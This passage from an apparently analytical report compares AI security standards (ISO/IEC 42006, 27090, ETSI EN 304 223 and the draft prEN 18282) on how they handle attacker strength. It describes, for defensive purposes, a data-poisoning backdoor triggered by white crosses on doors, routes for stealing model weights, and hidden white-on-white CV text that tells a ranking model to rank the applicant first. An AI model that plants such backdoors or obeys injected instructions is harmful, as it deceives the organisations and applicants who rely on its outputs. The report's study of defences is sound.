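ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Requirements for bodies providing audit and certification* (2025), numbered 42006, sets the rules for companies that audit against 42001. An auditor needs at least four years of practical experience in IT or data protection, at least one year of work related to AI, and 24 hours of training. Each member of the audit team has to know the risks of the client's business sector, and the team as a whole has to know every Annex A control and how organisations implement it. The competence requirements include knowledge of information security "if applicable", but not experience of breaking into systems.

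An auditor at the hospital would check whether the controls in the statement of applicability follow from the risk assessment. The auditor might then pick several dates on which someone replaced the model file and ask for proof that a second person had approved each change. The auditor would also ask about staff training, internal audits and whether senior managers review the results. The hospital could fail the audit if it had promised two-person approval and skipped it.

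Unlike a Common Criteria laboratory, the auditor would not try to replace the file, plant false training data or score the effort an attack would take. If the hospital had listed penetration tests (attempted break-ins by hired experts) among its controls, the auditor could ask for the reports, but the hospital would still have decided how skilled the testers should be and how long they had.

AI developers are harder to audit because the details of their defences are sensitive. Before the audit, the certification body has to ask whether the client will withhold any confidential material, such as source code or records of how effective its controls are. If the body decides it cannot audit adequately without this material, the audit cannot go ahead until the client arranges access. Otherwise, the client may receive a certificate even though the auditors never saw some of the security details.

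The certificate must identify the version of the statement of applicability it is based on and include a notice that it does not authorise labelling products, processes or services, so a company cannot use it to label a chatbot as certified. A buyer who wants to know which attackers the company planned for would need the statement itself. ISO/IEC say the statement should reflect all identified risks and the controls against them, and that organisations should make the controls available to interested parties "as appropriate". A cautious developer would probably share only an outline, because the full version would also help an attacker.

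According to Dhiman, certificates typically last three years, with surveillance audits every year. A developer may release several models in that time without a new certificate for each, because the certificate covers the developer's processes. This avoids the trouble that software updates cause under Common Criteria, but it also means the certificate cannot be strong evidence that any particular model is secure.

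Certificate holders already vary widely. AI Governance Handbook's *International Standards (ISO/IEC)* lists the AI developer Anthropic, which received its certificate in January 2025, followed by IBM's Granite models, the automation company UiPath and Changi Airport in Singapore. An airport and a frontier developer can therefore meet the same requirements, although they presumably need very different protection. These four examples don't show how many organisations hold certificates or whether holders suffer fewer break-ins.

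Anthropic's certificate also came six months before ISO/IEC published the rules for auditors. BSI's *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Requirements for bodies providing audit and certification* (2025) refers to "a new certification market" when explaining why auditors need their own competence criteria. Experienced auditors are evidently still scarce, because ISO/IEC let someone qualify to lead an audit team with experience of three 27001 audits instead of three 42001 audits for up to two years after the year of publication.

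### The case for and against

ISO/IEC defend the design mainly on the grounds that controls should suit the circumstances. The introduction to 42001 describes a risk-based approach as a way to apply the appropriate level of control to each use of AI, and mentions the need to balance governance with innovation. A sole trader with a chatbot and a company with a frontier model can both use the standard. That would be hard if it prescribed an attacker, who would be either too weak for the company or far too strong for the sole trader to afford to resist.

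Generic wording also lasts. The previous edition of 27002 was published in 2013 and replaced nine years later. A list of AI attacks from 2013 would not have included prompt injection against chatbots, but advice to restrict access to important files is still sound. The wording lasts partly because organisations have to do the updating themselves. Control 5.7 should make them do so, but a weekly newsletter may not be enough for a company whose attackers try to avoid publicity.

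Reuse may be the most practical advantage of 42001. It shares its structure with 27001 and with ISO 9001, the quality management standard, so a company can extend the internal audits and management reviews it already runs. Dhiman argues that one library of controls and evidence can serve 42001, NIST's framework and the EU AI Act together. In Dhiman's example of a system that helps radiologists decide which scans to read first, the same records of clinical validation, robustness tests and security work count towards all three. National bodies have also adopted 42001, so a multinational company can work from one set of requirements in many countries. Examples include the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Management system* (2024) and, through the European edition, Slovenia's *Information technology* (SIST, 2026).

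However, outsiders can learn very little from the certificate about which attackers would fail. The second developer's case shows why Gekker and colleagues want attacker profiles in AI standards. A certificate shows that an organisation runs a conforming management system. Dhiman, who otherwise favours using the standard, calls treating a certificate as proof of compliance with the EU AI Act "a category error". Treating it as proof that a model is secure would be much the same mistake. Dhiman also thinks the standard's general controls only partly address general-purpose models and AI agents.

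A defender of the standards could reply that ISO/IEC never offered the certificate as a measure of resistance to attack, and that the process is still worth having. Many break-ins start with ordinary lapses, such as an account left open after an employee leaves, and regular audits are good at catching those. This is a fair answer for the hospital, whose most likely attackers rely on such lapses. It is weaker for a frontier developer, because a state intelligence service can keep searching for other weaknesses once the ordinary lapses are fixed.

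ISO/IEC could bring the two positions closer by leaving the choice of attacker to the organisation but requiring it to name, in its statement of applicability, the strongest attacker it intends to resist. An auditor could then check whether the organisation had chosen its controls to resist that attacker, and a buyer could compare developers by the attackers they intend to resist. A sole trader would need to add only a sentence, but the auditor would need to know considerably more about attackers than ISO/IEC 42006 now requires.

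## ISO/IEC 27090: guidance arranged by type of attack

ISO/IEC 42001 leaves organisations to work out which attacks on their AI matter, and its control titles are little help to engineers. ISO/IEC 27090 is more helpful because it describes at least a dozen types of attack on AI and recommends measures against each. The security subcommittee, SC 27, began work on it in September 2022, and it was published on 14 October 2026. It is intended for "all types and sizes of organizations" that develop or use AI systems (ISO/IEC, 2026).

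### What the standard contains

ISO/IEC sell the standard, and the fullest free outline is *ISO/IEC 27090*, a web page on ISO27001security by the consultancy IsecT. The standard's main text has three parts. Clause 5 covers how ordinary information security applies to AI, which runs on the same servers and networks as other software. Clause 6 describes the types of compromise. Clause 7 covers mitigations and how they interact with the threats and with each other.

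The annexes map attacks to life-cycle stages and assets, describe AI versions of conventional attacks, and cover federated learning, in which several organisations train a model together without pooling their data.

Besides poisoning, evasion, model theft and prompt injection, the attacks include:

- membership inference, or working out whether a particular person's record was in the training data
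- model inversion, or reconstructing training data from a model's outputs
- output injection, in which the model's output carries an attack, such as malicious code, into another program

ISO/IEC 27090 covers each attack in about a page, which describes the attack, its possible consequences, and ways to detect and mitigate it. That is too short to explain a dozen competing defences against poisoning. The OWASP AI Exchange, a free online guide from a non-profit that publishes advice on software security, goes into far more detail.

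Rob van der Veer (2025), in *OWASP's role in standardization*, told the OWASP board that the AI Exchange had contributed its security framework to 27090. He founded the Exchange and works on the standard, so his account is first-hand, but he is an interested party. OWASP AI Exchange's *0. AI Security Overview* puts the contribution at 70 pages. ISO/IEC's (2025) draft for comment had only 46, so the committee must have cut or condensed much of the material. The Exchange is therefore a good guide to the reasoning behind the standard but not to its exact wording.

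### Data poisoning, from description to mitigation

According to OWASP AI Exchange's *3. Development-time threats*, an attacker can poison training data in storage, in transit or at a supplier. An attacker can also poison it through normal use of a product, for instance by creating fake accounts that praise an item until a recommendation model promotes it.

The consequences depend on what the attacker wants. Sabotage makes the model fail on ordinary inputs, so it is fairly easy to detect. A backdoor is much harder to find. In the Exchange's example, an attacker breaks into the training database for a missile's camera and adds pictures of houses labelled as fighter planes. A good set of test pictures may reveal this. But if the planted pictures show only houses with white crosses on their doors, the model will probably pass, because no test picture contains such a cross. The attacker can later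 trigger the error by painting crosses on doors. Engineers cannot find the backdoor by inspecting the model's weights, because humans cannot interpret them.

Many of the recommended controls are generic, such as encrypting the data, limiting access to it, screening staff, logging changes and storing hashes (digital fingerprints that reveal any alteration). According to the Exchange, ISO/IEC 27002 already covers most of these if the organisation adds training data and model weights to the list of assets it protects.

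The attack-specific controls try to remove poisoned examples or weaken their effect:

| Control | How it works | When it works badly |
|---|---|---|
| Add clean training data | Clean examples outnumber the poisoned ones | The attacker has planted many examples |
| Screen the data | Statistical tests flag unusual examples, or examples that make the model worse | A skilled attacker has made the examples look normal |
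| Distort the data | Noise or image compression blurs the backdoor's trigger | The attacker can reach the data after the distortion |
| Train several models on random parts of the data | Operators ignore a model that disagrees with the others | The attacker has planted many examples |
| Prune or retrain the finished model | Removing spare neurons, or training again on clean data, erases the trigger | The organisation lacks access to the weights, or the expertise |

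Retraining can take little data and computing time. Selective amnesia first makes the model forget everything, by training it on clean data with random labels, and then retrains it on its proper task. It can work with clean data amounting to 0.1% of the original training set, and the defender does not need to know what the trigger looks like. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, it was about 30 times faster than training from scratch. MNIST is a very small problem by current standards, so that figure is weak evidence of how long the method would take on a large language model.

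These controls affect one another, which is presumably why ISO/IEC included interactions in clause 7. Distortion protects the data only if the attacker cannot access the distorted copy, so the Exchange recommends a separate, trusted environment for training. Adding clean data can make the model forget rare but legitimate cases, and strict screening can delete them. Federated learning avoids a central store of data that a thief could steal, but it gives every participant a chance to poison the model.

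The Exchange marks most of the attack-specific controls in the table as "Not covered yet in ISO/IEC standards". Covering these controls is probably the most useful thing 27090 can do for engineers.

### Model theft, from description to mitigation

NIST's classification of attacks leaves break-ins to conventional cybersecurity. OWASP AI Exchange treats them as one of several ways to steal a model:

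| Route | Stage | What the attacker needs | Main controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Query the model and train a copy on its answers | In operation | Permission to use the model | Limit queries, restrict access, monitor use |
| Break into the system that runs the model | In operation | A way into the live servers | Encrypt the stored model, run it in a protected area of the processor |
| Copy the model from the engineering environment | Development | Inside access, a compromised code repository or weak storage | Screen staff, separate the environments, hide the weights from engineers even while in use |

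NIST calls the first route model extraction. The Exchange calls it "model exfiltration", but other writers often use that term for copying the weights, so readers should check which attack a document describes.

Model theft can result in the loss of intellectual property, for example to a competitor. The thief can also use the copy to prepare further attacks. Someone who wants to get a prompt injection past a chatbot's defences can test thousands of versions on a stolen copy, without query limits or monitoring, and then use the one that works. Preventing theft therefore also helps defend against prompt injection and evasion.

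The advice therefore depends on whether the model is already public. If anyone can download it, an attacker does not need to steal it, so the organisation can drop the controls against model theft. However, it should expect attackers to practise attacks on their own copies.

### Whether the advice changes with the attacker

The advice on data poisoning in ISO/IEC 27090 is the same whether the attacker is a prankster or a state intelligence service. If a developer trains a model on web pages, a prankster might post false facts on a few public sites. An intelligence service could take over lapsed web addresses that a popular dataset still links to, fill them with examples designed to pass the developer's screening, and recruit someone who labels the data.

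Parts of the OWASP AI Exchange do distinguish between attackers by their access. Distorting the training data has "no effect" against someone who can alter the distorted copy. Its *2. Input threats* makes a similar exception for limits on access and query volume, which don't help when the attacker can prepare the attack on the same or a similar model. These warnings help an engineer identify which assumption to check before relying on a control.

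ISO/IEC 27090 says much less about attackers' skill. The section on screening training data warns that "sophisticated attackers" can make poisoned examples blend in, and suggests complementary controls where screening is unreliable. The document does not set out separate controls for unskilled and sophisticated attackers, or explain how to tell whether a defence would stop a sophisticated attacker.

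The organisation considers the attacker's motive and budget earlier, when it assesses its risks. OWASP AI Exchange lists capabilities, tools, budget, motive and the chance of getting caught among the factors that affect likelihood. If poisoning would substantially benefit a group of attackers, the training data needs "a high level of protection", though the organisation has to decide what counts as high.

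An organisation that expects a strong attacker can adapt this approach by choosing stricter settings and hiring better testers. Many of the controls are adjustable, for example in the amount of noise or the threshold at which screening rejects an example, and the Exchange advises organisations to tune these settings to the risk and test them in simulations. But a test against known poisoned datasets shows only that the defence catches known methods, and a state service can develop new ones. The Exchange also says that tests for distortion "will not give conclusive results" because an attacker may be cleverer than the tester.

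The scope and clause headings of 27090 do not distinguish between stronger and weaker attackers, and a page per attack leaves little room to do so. The guidance is therefore specific to the type of attack and perhaps, like the Exchange, to the attacker's access, but not to the attacker's skill or resources. Common Criteria, by contrast, uses a points table to measure the effort behind an attack, regardless of its type.

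### Insiders, accidents and misuse

In June 2026, before publication, ISO27001security's *AI security standard 27090* objected that the standard concentrated on deliberate attacks and gave too little attention to accidents, insiders and harm beyond the organisation that owns the AI. The ISO27001security outline makes most of the same criticisms of the published edition and adds that the standard does not cover people who misuse AI against others, such as hackers who use a chatbot to learn new techniques.

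The criticism about accidents concerns the scope that ISO/IEC chose. The 2025 draft covered "security threats and failures", according to ISO/IEC, but the published scope refers to "security threats and compromises specific to" AI systems. Failures such as design flaws and power cuts no longer clearly belong. The narrower scope is defensible, because ISO/IEC 23894 already covers risks such as faulty hardware. However, an organisation that uses only 27090 may look for poisoned notes and miss mistyped ones, even though a false statement in a patient's summary is just as dangerous whichever kind of note it came from.

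The standard covers threats to AI systems, not threats from them, so misuse also falls outside its scope. However, the two kinds of threat overlap when someone steals a very capable model and uses it to harm other people. According to ISO27001security, the standard discusses "organisational" consequences, which would leave out that harm.

The criticism is strongest on insiders, because the scope does not exclude them. An employee who plants false training data is attacking an AI system in the sense the scope describes. OWASP AI Exchange acknowledges that insiders could carry out several of the poisoning attacks, and mentions insider access as a way to steal a model. According to ISO27001security, ISO/IEC's companion standard on AI privacy also lists insider risk as a threat.

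ISO/IEC 27090 may lack a section on insiders partly because it arranges its guidance by type of attack, and being an insider is not a type of attack. Insiders can nevertheless carry out most of the attacks with fewer obstacles. Clause 5 refers readers to ordinary security controls, and ISO/IEC 27002 includes staff screening and access control. However, these generic controls do not address the case of a researcher who needs to use a model's weights every day but must not be able to take a copy away.

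ISO27001security also questions the emphasis on detecting attacks, which could imply that controls are useless until someone notices an attack. Encryption and access limits work even if nobody notices. This matters most against skilled intruders, who are the hardest to detect.

### Guidance without requirements

The standard's stated aim is to identify "recommended measures", according to a passage that ISO27001security quotes from the published text. ISO/IEC dropped "Guidance for" from the title shortly before publication, but the scope is still limited to providing information. An organisation can therefore ignore the guidance on poisoning without failing an audit.

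The recommendations can become binding indirectly. If a company certified to ISO/IEC 42001 adopts data screening from 27090 and lists it in its statement of applicability, the auditor can check that the screening takes place. A customer could also write the measure into a contract, but would need to specify details such as how often to screen and what to do with suspicious examples.

There are good reasons not to make these measures compulsory yet. Requirements have to be objectively verifiable, and nobody can verify that a large model contains no backdoor. A committee could require an organisation to screen its data, but nobody could confirm that the screening had worked. OWASP AI Exchange also warns that many of the controls are expensive and can make a model less accurate, so requiring all of them could make some systems worse.

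A buyer who hears that a supplier "follows ISO/IEC 27090" can conclude that the supplier has probably considered the main types of attack, but still does not know which measures it took or how well they work.

### The hospital and the developer

The hospital, which fine-tunes a free model on its patient notes, would get a good deal from guidance of this kind. OWASP AI Exchange supplies questions for narrowing down the list of attacks:

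- Who trained the model? A supplier did and then the hospital did, so either the downloaded model or the hospital's own notes could contain poison.
- Does the system insert untrusted text into prompts? It does if doctors use it to summarise letters from outside, so prompt injection is possible.
- Is the training data sensitive? It is, so the hospital has to prevent the model from repeating it.
- Is the model worth stealing? Only for any patient notes that the fine-tuned copy has memorised.

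The hospital should also ask who would gain from each attack. In the Exchange's example, a patient who sends in a photograph for a skin diagnosis normally has no reason to fool the model, but might have one if a diagnosis could support a compensation claim against a restaurant. This lets a hospital with a small security team set aside unlikely attacks and focus on checking the source of the downloaded model, protecting the notes and having a doctor check the summaries.

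The frontier developer probably knows most of these techniques, and its researchers may have invented some of them. It could still use 27090 to check for omissions and to agree on terms with its data suppliers. In the Exchange, it would find sensible measures against theft of the weights, such as separating its environments and hiding the weights from its own engineers. It would have to find out for itself how long those measures would delay a state intelligence service.

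## ETSI EN 304 223: one baseline for all AI systems

ISO/IEC 27090 contains only guidance, but the European standards body ETSI has written a baseline for AI with binding requirements. *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (EN 304 223, 2025) covers any AI system intended for deployment, from a small firm's chatbot to a frontier model. It excludes systems that academics build purely for research.

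The standard groups 13 principles into five life-cycle phases: secure design, development, deployment, maintenance and end of life. Each principle contains numbered provisions, most of which name who has to act. A Developer creates or adapts a model or system, a System Operator deploys or maintains one, and a Data Custodian controls who may use the data and keeps it accurate. End-users are the employees and consumers who use the system. One organisation can have several of these roles.

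### From a British code to a European standard

The standard began as British policy. In November 2023 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published guidelines on developing AI securely, and the UK's technology department based a draft code on them. In a mid-2024 consultation on the draft, 80% of respondents endorsed the plan, and support for individual principles ranged from 83% to 90%. This suggests that the principles were uncontroversial, but it isn't evidence that they stop attacks. The UK government published its voluntary *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025) in January 2025, having planned from the start to submit it to ETSI.

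ETSI published its version in April 2025 as a technical specification, TS 104 223. To become a European standard, it had to go through consultation and a ballot of national standards bodies. Hall's *Working towards a European baseline for secure AI* describes this process from the British government's side. ETSI adopted the standard on 8 December 2025, and national bodies had until 30 September 2026 to adopt it and withdraw any conflicting standards.

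The wording hardly changed when the voluntary Code became an ETSI standard. ETSI's definition of end-users still mentions "the voluntary Code", and both texts define "affected entities" as those "not directly affected" by AI systems, presumably by mistake. The main change was in status. ETSI expects the new status to bring wider adoption and more credibility (*A world first*, 2026). It also says the standard can support the cybersecurity provisions of the EU AI Act, although the Act's cybersecurity rule has its own draft standard, prEN 18282.

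### Counting the requirements

The standard has 72 provisions. Of these, 45 use only "shall", 23 use only "should" and four use both, so 49 are at least partly binding.

| Phase | Principles | "Shall" only | Both | "Should" only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secure design | 1–4 | 15 | 3 | 8 |
| Secure development | 5–9 | 21 | 1 | 9 |
| Secure deployment | 10 | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| Secure maintenance | 11–12 | 3 | 0 | 5 |
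| Secure end of life | 13 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 1–13 | 45 | 4 | 23 |

All six provisions on the supply chain are binding, but four of the six on testing and three of the four on monitoring are recommendations. For example, operators must log what users and the system do, but ETSI only recommends analysing the logs.

### Fixed measures and open decisions

Some binding provisions specify measures that an outsider could easily check. Developers must release cryptographic hashes of any model components they share. Developers and operators must publish a vulnerability disclosure policy, which tells outsiders how to report a flaw.

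Principle 3, on evaluating threats and managing risks, leaves much more to the discretion of developers and operators. They "shall analyse threats", but ETSI only recommends that their threat modelling address AI-specific attacks, such as data poisoning and membership inference. None of the 72 provisions mentions prompt injection by name, although ETSI cites it in the introduction as one reason AI needs special attention.

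Prompt injection fits ETSI's definition of an adversarial attack, and a provision under Principle 2 requires organisations to design systems that "withstand adversarial AI attacks". Taken literally, this would probably rule out any language model that reads untrusted text. ETSI can hardly intend that, since it accepts under Principle 3 that "a higher level of risk will remain in AI systems" whatever controls they have. "Withstand" must therefore mean resisting attacks up to some strength, which ETSI doesn't specify.

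Once operators have identified the risks, they choose controls based on factors including cost and their "corporate risk tolerance". ISO/IEC 42001 gives much the same freedom. However, ETSI also requires developers to tell operators about any threats they cannot resolve, and operators to tell end-users, so a developer cannot accept a risk on its customers' behalf without telling them.

The principles on infrastructure, supply chain and testing mix fixed measures with open decisions:

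| Principle | What ETSI fixes | What the organisation decides |
|---|---|---|
| 6: Infrastructure | Separate environments for development and tuning, a published disclosure policy, plans for incidents and recovery | Which access controls are "appropriate", and how to protect the interface that customers' programs use |
| 7: Supply chain | Written reasons for using a poorly documented model, a risk assessment of it, new evaluations of any released model before use | Which reasons are good enough, which evaluations to run, what result is acceptable |
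| 9: Testing | Security testing before release and before deployment | How long the tests last, how skilled the testers are, what counts as a pass |

The word "attacker" appears only once in the provisions, in an example about limiting how often customers can query a model. ETSI recommends independent testers with relevant skills, but an organisation could meet the binding part of Principle 9 in an afternoon using its own staff. A Common Criteria laboratory, by contrast, has to act as an attacker of a stated strength.

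Hall describes the requirements as "clear, testable". The disclosure policy requirement fits that description, but requirements that use words like "appropriate" fit it less well. ISO/IEC tell their own committees to keep similar subjective phrases out of requirements.

### Checking conformance

ETSI describes a companion document, TS 104 216, as guidance on how to evaluate and validate AI systems against the standard's provisions. The document was still in development when the trade association techUK published *ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security*.

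Any assessment method has to cover both kinds of provision. An assessor can confirm in minutes that a company has published a disclosure policy. For an open provision, the assessor can either accept the company's own reasoning, as an ISO/IEC 42001 auditor largely does, or judge independently whether the controls are strong enough. An independent judgement requires an agreed attacker strength to judge against, and the standard has no equivalent of the Common Criteria points or the IEC 62443 levels.

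ETSI's implementation guide, TR 104 128, provides more detail on particular cases of AI use, such as a hospital chatbot that gives health advice and a law firm that combines an open-access model with confidential casework. ETSI (2026) also announced a report on generative AI, TR 104 159, with more prescriptive specifications where necessary.

### Evidence from Cyber Essentials

EN 304 223 is only a year old, so the best evidence on whether a generic baseline works comes from ordinary IT. The UK government's Cyber Essentials scheme, launched in 2014, covers five areas: firewalls, secure configuration, user access, malware protection and security updates. For the basic certificate, an organisation assesses itself and an outside body verifies the answers. Cyber Essentials Plus adds independent testing.

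The scheme is designed to stop commodity attackers, who use tools that anyone can find online. The NCSC compares them to a thief who tries a front door to see if it is unlocked. The scheme does not address more advanced, targeted attacks.

The most direct evidence comes from two technical studies by Such and colleagues, cited in Pye Tait Consulting's government-commissioned *Cyber Essentials Scheme Impact Evaluation* (2024). The first, from 2015, examined 200 vulnerabilities that attackers could exploit over the internet. The controls mitigated 99% of them, and none were mitigated without the controls. The second, from 2019, found 137 vulnerabilities that applied to at least one of 20 small and medium-sized firms. The controls fully mitigated 69% and partly mitigated another 29%. These are good results, but they count vulnerabilities rather than break-ins, and few firms start with no controls.

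Insurance data come closer to measuring actual harm. The NCSC reported 80% fewer claims from organisations with Cyber Essentials certification than from uncertified ones with the same policy. In *Cyber Essentials 10 years on*, a UK government speech marking the scheme's tenth anniversary, a minister said that certified organisations were 92% less likely to claim and that the government could now "prove" the scheme's value.

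That is too strong, because organisations choose whether to get certified. The Record reported that just over 31,000 of more than five million eligible organisations held a certificate, which is fewer than 1%. Those that get certified are probably more careful in other ways too. Business size may bias the comparison in the opposite direction, because large businesses probably attract more attacks and about 31% of them are certified, compared with 0.2% of those with fewer than ten staff. The insurance figures are consistent with a large benefit, but they can't show how much of the difference is due to the controls.

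Pye Tait Consulting's own survey does not settle the matter. It compared 606 current and former certificate holders with 516 organisations that had never held one. Most of the first group heard about the survey through certification bodies or the company that runs the scheme, so they were not a random sample. The researchers also could not match similar organisations across the two groups, and they did not measure attacks, which organisations may experience rarely or be reluctant to disclose.

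Among certificate holders, 82% were confident that the controls had improved their protection against common threats. But uncertified organisations were about as confident in their own security, which Pye Tait Consulting attributed to likely overconfidence. Certificate holders could be overconfident too. Certification itself may also have changed fairly little, because holders thought they would have adopted most of the controls anyway, with average ratings between 8.4 and 9.2 out of 10 for the five areas.

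### What the evidence means for AI

The technical studies indicate that a short list of generic controls probably stops many commodity attacks on ordinary IT. The same controls should also stop many such attacks on the computers and accounts around an AI system. A criminal group that breaks in through an out-of-date program does so in much the same way whether the files it finds contain invoices or a model.

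The evidence applies much less to attacks on the model itself. Cyber Essentials works partly by making organisations install existing fixes, but no update makes a language model reliably ignore injected instructions. In ordinary IT, the attacks that take the least skill are often the easiest to stop. Prompt injection takes little skill but is hard to stop, so a baseline for AI may not stop even unskilled attackers. The evidence also does not cover state attackers, whom Cyber Essentials was never meant to stop.

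There is still a good case for a baseline. Most attackers are unsophisticated, and a small firm without a security specialist needs guidance on what to do first. Micro and small organisations hold 69% of basic Cyber Essentials certificates. Larger organisations can benefit too. One large business told Pye Tait Consulting that the scheme had alerted it to 500 to 600 end-of-life machines that nobody would otherwise have been watching.

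A fixed list of controls can also cover gaps that a management system leaves. Of 53 surveyed organisations with an ISO/IEC 27001 certificate but no Cyber Essentials certificate, 42% said they met only some of the Cyber Essentials controls. The sample is small, but the result is a reason to value ETSI's fixed measures more than its open ones. ETSI's 72 provisions are also a lot for a small firm, compared with the five areas of control in Cyber Essentials.

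Critics of baselines worry that people come to treat them as sufficient. The UK government encourages this in *Cyber Essentials scheme*, which says the scheme helps protect against "almost all cyber threats". For 53% of the certificate holders surveyed, the scheme was the only outside check on their security.

The same survey is somewhat reassuring, since 76% said they had taken further steps beyond the controls. Certificate holders were also more worried about a successful attack than uncertified organisations (5.8 out of 10 compared with 3.7). The bigger problem may be how buyers use certificates. Of the certificate holders, 61% said they were more likely to choose a certified supplier, but a certificate doesn't show whether a supplier is protected against stronger attackers.

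### What the hospital and the developer would have to do

The hospital counts as a Developer because it adapts a model, and it is also a System Operator and a Data Custodian. The frontier developer has the same three roles if it runs the model it trained. Almost all the provisions therefore apply to both.

The hospital would have to run its own evaluations of the free model before using it, and justify its choice in writing if the model was poorly documented. It would also have to tell doctors about the system's limitations and likely failures, and warn them before changing the model. These are sensible demands that a small security team could meet.

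One binding provision allows training data that is not based on public data only in the training and development environments, which fits the hospital badly because doctors need the same patient notes in the live records system. An assessor would presumably apply the rule only to the copy made for training. The standard only recommends testing whether the model's outputs reveal patient notes, which is one of the hospital's most important tests, though the general duty to protect sensitive data arguably requires it.

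The frontier developer would have to separate its development environments, give staff no more access than they need and protect its customer interface against attack. The only provision that mentions model weights requires "proportionate protections" where the weights could be confidential. ETSI doesn't say whether this means proportionate to the value of the weights, the cost of the controls or the strength of the likely attacker. A developer that planned only for attacks by criminals could therefore claim to conform, as it could under ISO/IEC 42001.

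## prEN 18282: the draft standard for the EU AI Act's cybersecurity rule

Article 15(5) of the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to make them resilient against outsiders who try to alter a system's use, outputs or performance by exploiting its weaknesses. The technical solutions must be "appropriate to the relevant circumstances and the risks", which is similar to ETSI's term "proportionate". High-risk systems include those that help decide who gets a job or a loan, and AI in some regulated products, such as many medical devices. Providers of general-purpose models have separate duties.

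CEN and CENELEC are writing a standard that spells out what Article 15(5) requires in practice. They sent the draft, *Artificial intelligence* (CEN-CENELEC, 2026), to national standards bodies in May 2026. It is numbered prEN 18282 ("pr" marks a draft) and, unlike ETSI EN 304 223, is mainly for high-risk systems.

### Why "appropriate" needs criteria

Suppose a company sells software that ranks job applications, which the Act lists as a high-risk use. Applicants might try to cheat by adding white text on a white background that instructs the model to rank them first. The company filters out invisible text and considers that appropriate. A regulator thinks the company should also have prepared for applicants who use a tool to reword a CV repeatedly until its score rises. Article 15(5) gives them no way to settle the disagreement.

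A harmonised standard of the kind the European Commission has requested could settle what counts as "appropriate", but only if its criteria are clear. If the standard just repeated the word, the company could gain a presumption of conformity with the Act by declaring its own filter appropriate. For hiring software, the Act also lets the provider assess conformity itself, so no outside body would have to agree before the product went on sale.

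According to its scope, the draft will provide "objective criteria" for deciding whether a solution "adequately achieves a given vulnerability-related goal". Such a goal concerns a weakness in the system, but whether the system meets it also depends on the attacker. For example, "No more than 2% of manipulated applications may reach the top ten" is an objective criterion, but the result depends on how skilfully the attacker manipulated the applications.

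### The steps in the draft

The clauses follow the order in which a provider would work. For the recruitment company, the steps might go like this:

1. It determines the circumstances, such as what the software is for, how customers run it and which assets need protection. A binding annex covers assets specific to AI.
2. It identifies vulnerabilities. For example, the model reads text that a human recruiter cannot see.
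3. It identifies threats that could exploit them, such as hidden instructions in a CV.
4. It decides which risks are relevant and which it will accept.
5. It selects and implements measures.
6. It tests the system against acceptance criteria, and tests again at certain points in the life cycle.
7. It documents each step and writes instructions for its customers.

In this process, the provider has to consider deployment context before anything else. CEN-CENELEC define "circumstances" rather narrowly, though, as specific, short-term conditions, and use "environment" for a system's long-term physical, digital and organisational factors. A flood of fake applications after a round of layoffs would clearly be a circumstance, but a foreign government's lasting interest in a company fits neither definition especially well.

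### Five kinds of attack, five kinds of measure

Article 15(5) lists data poisoning, model poisoning, evasion, confidentiality attacks and model flaws, and calls for measures to "prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control for" them where appropriate. In the clause on measures, CEN-CENELEC give each combination of threat and action its own heading. The 25 headings average under half a page each. The entries below are illustrations for the recruitment company, not the committee's wording.

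| | Prevent | Detect | Respond | Resolve | Control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data poisoning | Take past hiring records only from verified customers | Flag records that shift the rankings sharply | Stop training on the suspect batch | Delete the batch and retrain | Keep one customer's data out of other customers' models |
| Model poisoning | Check the hash of any downloaded model | Compare its rankings with those of a clean copy | Take the altered model offline | Restore the clean copy | Limit what the model can reach on the network |
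| Evasion | Train on manipulated applications | Flag text that a human cannot see | Send the application to a person | Retrain on the new trick | Never reject anyone on the score alone |
| Confidentiality attacks | Return a rank instead of a detailed score | Watch for long runs of similar queries | Block the account | Retrain without the exposed records | Cap each customer's queries |
| Model flaws | Review the design before release | Test after every update | Switch off the faulty function | Release a corrected version | Keep an older model ready |

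CEN-CENELEC uses "measure" as the general word for a control and reserves "control" for measures that limit or manage the consequences of an attack over time. "Control" therefore has a different meaning in this draft than in ISO/IEC 27002. Model flaws are an odd item on the list, since a flaw is a weakness that exists whether or not anyone attacks it, but the committee had to follow the Act, which includes them.

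Prompt injection does not appear in Article 15(5). CEN-CENELEC define its direct and indirect forms, and cover threats to generative models in a separate subclause of about a page, without the five-part division. That is more than ETSI's provisions offer, but short for an attack so hard to stop. Some injections may also count as data poisoning, because their definition of poisoning includes poisoned data that a finished model retrieves while in use.

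The draft is less clear about theft of model weights. It defines model theft as copying the model or its parameters, either "through direct access" or through repeated queries, and classes it as a confidentiality attack. But a note describes confidentiality attacks as exploiting a system's observable outputs, responses or interfaces, which fits querying a model much better than copying a file from a server. The introduction also excludes conventional cybersecurity requirements for the computers that support an AI system, so providers would have to look elsewhere for most of the measures that keep intruders away from the weights file. The draft refers to a security management system only in an informative annex, which is not binding.

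### Where attackers come in

The clause on identifying threats is the natural place to describe an attacker, but the draft's introduction gives attacks such as data poisoning and model poisoning as its examples of threats. In NIST's terms, these are threat events, not threat sources. If the committee uses "threat" this way throughout, the recruitment company could complete the threat identification step by listing attacks, without recording who would carry them out.

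Attackers also matter when estimating risk, because CEN-CENELEC, like NIST, define risk partly by the probability of an incident. The company can hardly estimate that probability without considering who might attack and what motives and means they have. Thousands of applicants have a motive to cheat, and a free chatbot can reword their CVs. An intelligence service has far greater means but seldom has a reason to influence who gets an accounting job.

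The draft is less clear about insiders. Its stated aim is resilience against "unauthorized third parties", a phrase from the Act. An engineer at the company who is authorised to change the model and secretly makes it favour a friend is arguably neither unauthorised nor a third party. The definition of "attack", which the committee took from ISO/IEC 27000, is not limited to unauthorised third parties. A careful provider would include its own staff among the possible attackers, but a provider that left them out could defend that reading.

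The draft refers to attackers most explicitly in a subclause called "Attacker knowledge assumptions". This subclause is in the part on adversarial testing, which covers inputs designed to mislead a model, and it shares one page with three other subclauses. The parts on poisoning and confidentiality tests have no similar heading.

### What the tester knows

Testers distinguish white-box from black-box tests much as NIST distinguishes attackers, with grey-box tests in between. A grey-box tester might know which public model the company started from but not how it changed the model.

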